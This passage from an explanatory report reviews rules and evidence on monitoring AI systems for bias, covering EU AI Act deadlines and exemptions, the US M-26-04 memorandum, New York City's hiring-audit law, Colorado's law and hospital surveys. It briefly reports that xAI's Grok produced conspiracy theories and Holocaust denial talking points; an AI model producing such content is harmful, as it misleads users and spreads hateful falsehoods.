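In non-binding slides about the proposal, the European Commission explained, when discussing Article 86, that high-risk duties outside the postponed sections may already apply but "do not yet have practical effect". The final law postpones the same three sections, and the reasoning fits Article 72, the monitoring duty, equally well. In practice, compulsory monitoring therefore starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

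Many older systems will escape even then. If a provider has put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules will apply only if its design later changes significantly. The provider can even go on selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. (The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still gives August 2026 as the cutoff for older systems, the date before the amendment.)

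This exemption makes sense for a machine whose behaviour depends mainly on its design, but less so for AI, whose fairness can drift even if the design stays the same. A recruitment tool released in November 2027 could stay on sale to private employers for years without its provider having to look for this drift.

### Permission to use sensitive data

The original AI Act made an exception to EU data protection law so that providers of high-risk systems could use sensitive data, such as race, to check for bias. The amendment's new Article 4a extends this exception to deployers and to other AI systems and models. The European Commission gives customer-service chatbots, content moderation and recommender systems as examples.

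The conditions are strict. An organisation may use sensitive data only if:

- it strictly needs them to detect and correct bias that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination;
- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- it secures the data, limits their reuse and controls who has access;
- it does not give other parties access to them;
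- it deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- it records why it needed them.

The Commission had proposed relaxing "strictly necessary" to "necessary" in the last of these conditions, but the final text keeps the stricter wording.

Two of the conditions could complicate long-term monitoring. An operator that deletes its data after a correction has to collect new data to find out whether the correction lasted. Lawyers would also have to decide whether the ban on access by others allows the encrypted method that He and colleagues suggest, in which an independent third party collects applicants' answers.

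Article 4a permits the use of specially protected data to look for bias, but does not by itself oblige anyone to look. This removes one excuse for not checking, but a company that would rather not know can still choose not to collect the data. Companies could already compare groups by sex and age under the ordinary data protection rules, because neither is a specially protected category.

### American rules on ideological bias

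The US government has introduced a reporting duty for a different kind of bias. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), usually known as M-26-04, White House budget director Russell Vought set rules for federal agencies that buy large language models. The document carries out President Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

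Models that agencies buy must follow two principles. Truth-seeking means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to give their users a way to report outputs that break these principles. Vendors must also accept feedback, but a general email inbox is enough. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

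Neither principle concerns how a system treats protected groups. A model could give balanced answers about immigration policy and still misunderstand people with weak English more often than other users. Agencies may ask vendors for the results of bias tests, but the memorandum's example of such a test uses paired prompts on political topics, much like Anthropic's test of even-handedness.

The reporting duty also covers only people who use the models at an agency. If an official uses a chatbot to summarise someone's benefit claim, the claimant has no guaranteed way to report a problem. The memorandum does not require anyone to combine reports and look for patterns. An earlier budget office memorandum, M-25-21 of April 2025, comes closer to requiring fairness monitoring, because agencies must monitor high-impact AI for adverse effects, including possible violations of civil rights.

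The administration's argument for M-26-04 is that public servants need reliable answers, free of a developer's political agenda. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, supports that aim. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, calls the memorandum a good starting point and welcomes the feedback channels. Her objections are mostly about enforcement:

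- Vendors can rely on their own evaluations, although they benefit from good results.
- Agencies have to amend existing contracts only where practicable, and most leading developers already had contracts.
- Complaints usually go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down, and the public does not see them.

The last objection is only partly fair, because agencies must have their own reporting process as well as the vendor's. But the memorandum does not specify who should review those reports, and it does not require agencies to publish them. Hickok's example of weak enforcement is xAI's model Grok. Her group and others had warned the budget office that Grok produced conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial talking points, yet the government kept expanding its use. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

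### Hiring audits in New York and Colorado's law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use certain automated hiring and promotion tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, using the same ratio as the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. It also doesn't require the audit to cover age or disability.

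If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 40 of them are men, men are four times as likely as women to get an interview.

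Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide whether theirs does, and outsiders cannot check. An employer with a poor audit result also has a reason to claim that its tool is exempt, since publishing the result could lead to a discrimination lawsuit.

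New York City has done little to check whether companies comply with Local Law 144. The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, criticised the responsible city department for relying on complaints, of which it had received only two in two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Complaints are a poor basis for enforcing this law because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved.

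As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and required deployers to review their systems every year. Lawmakers then postponed its start from February to June 2026, which gave them another session to revise it. The 2024 text therefore may not reflect what Colorado requires now.

### How many organisations monitor for bias

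The most detailed figures come from American hospitals. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, of which 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data, but only 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to run these tests, so patients at poorer hospitals may be less protected.

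*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024* (2025), a federal analysis of the next survey, gives higher figures. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 82% evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias, and 79% evaluated or monitored it after deployment. The apparent increase in bias testing may be partly due to differences in how the two analyses counted hospitals that tested only some of their models.

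Neither analysis establishes how many hospitals monitor for bias after introducing a model. The 2024 figures imply that between 53% and 74% of hospitals did both bias testing and some evaluation after introduction. But a hospital could have tested for bias once, before introducing the model, and tracked only accuracy afterwards. The figures are also self-reported, and a single comparison of men and women would count as bias testing just as a thorough programme would.

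There is less evidence on companies. In a 2025 survey by Pacific AI, which sells AI governance tools, 48% of organisations reported monitoring their deployed AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. This figure does not cover differences between groups separately, so the share that monitors for bias could be much lower.

### Whether legal duties make systems fairer

None of these studies shows that a legal duty made an AI system fairer. Wright and colleagues counted published documents and the comptroller examined enforcement, but neither measured whether women or minority applicants had a better chance of being hired. The EU's monitoring duty has had no practical effect yet, so there are no results to measure.

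The Meta settlement is the closest thing to a positive example, because housing advertisements reached more balanced audiences under it. Unlike Local Law 144, it set numerical targets and funded regular checks, and a court could enforce them. One settlement with one company cannot show which of these features mattered, but employers have much more reason to improve a figure when they must meet a target than when they must only publish it.

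Because the EU exempts older systems, some recruitment tools will have to meet the monitoring rules from December 2027 while similar ones released earlier will not. Researchers could examine the law's effect by running an audit study on both kinds each year. Providers can choose when to release a tool, so the two groups may differ in other ways, but a baseline test before the deadline would help separate those differences from the effect of the law.
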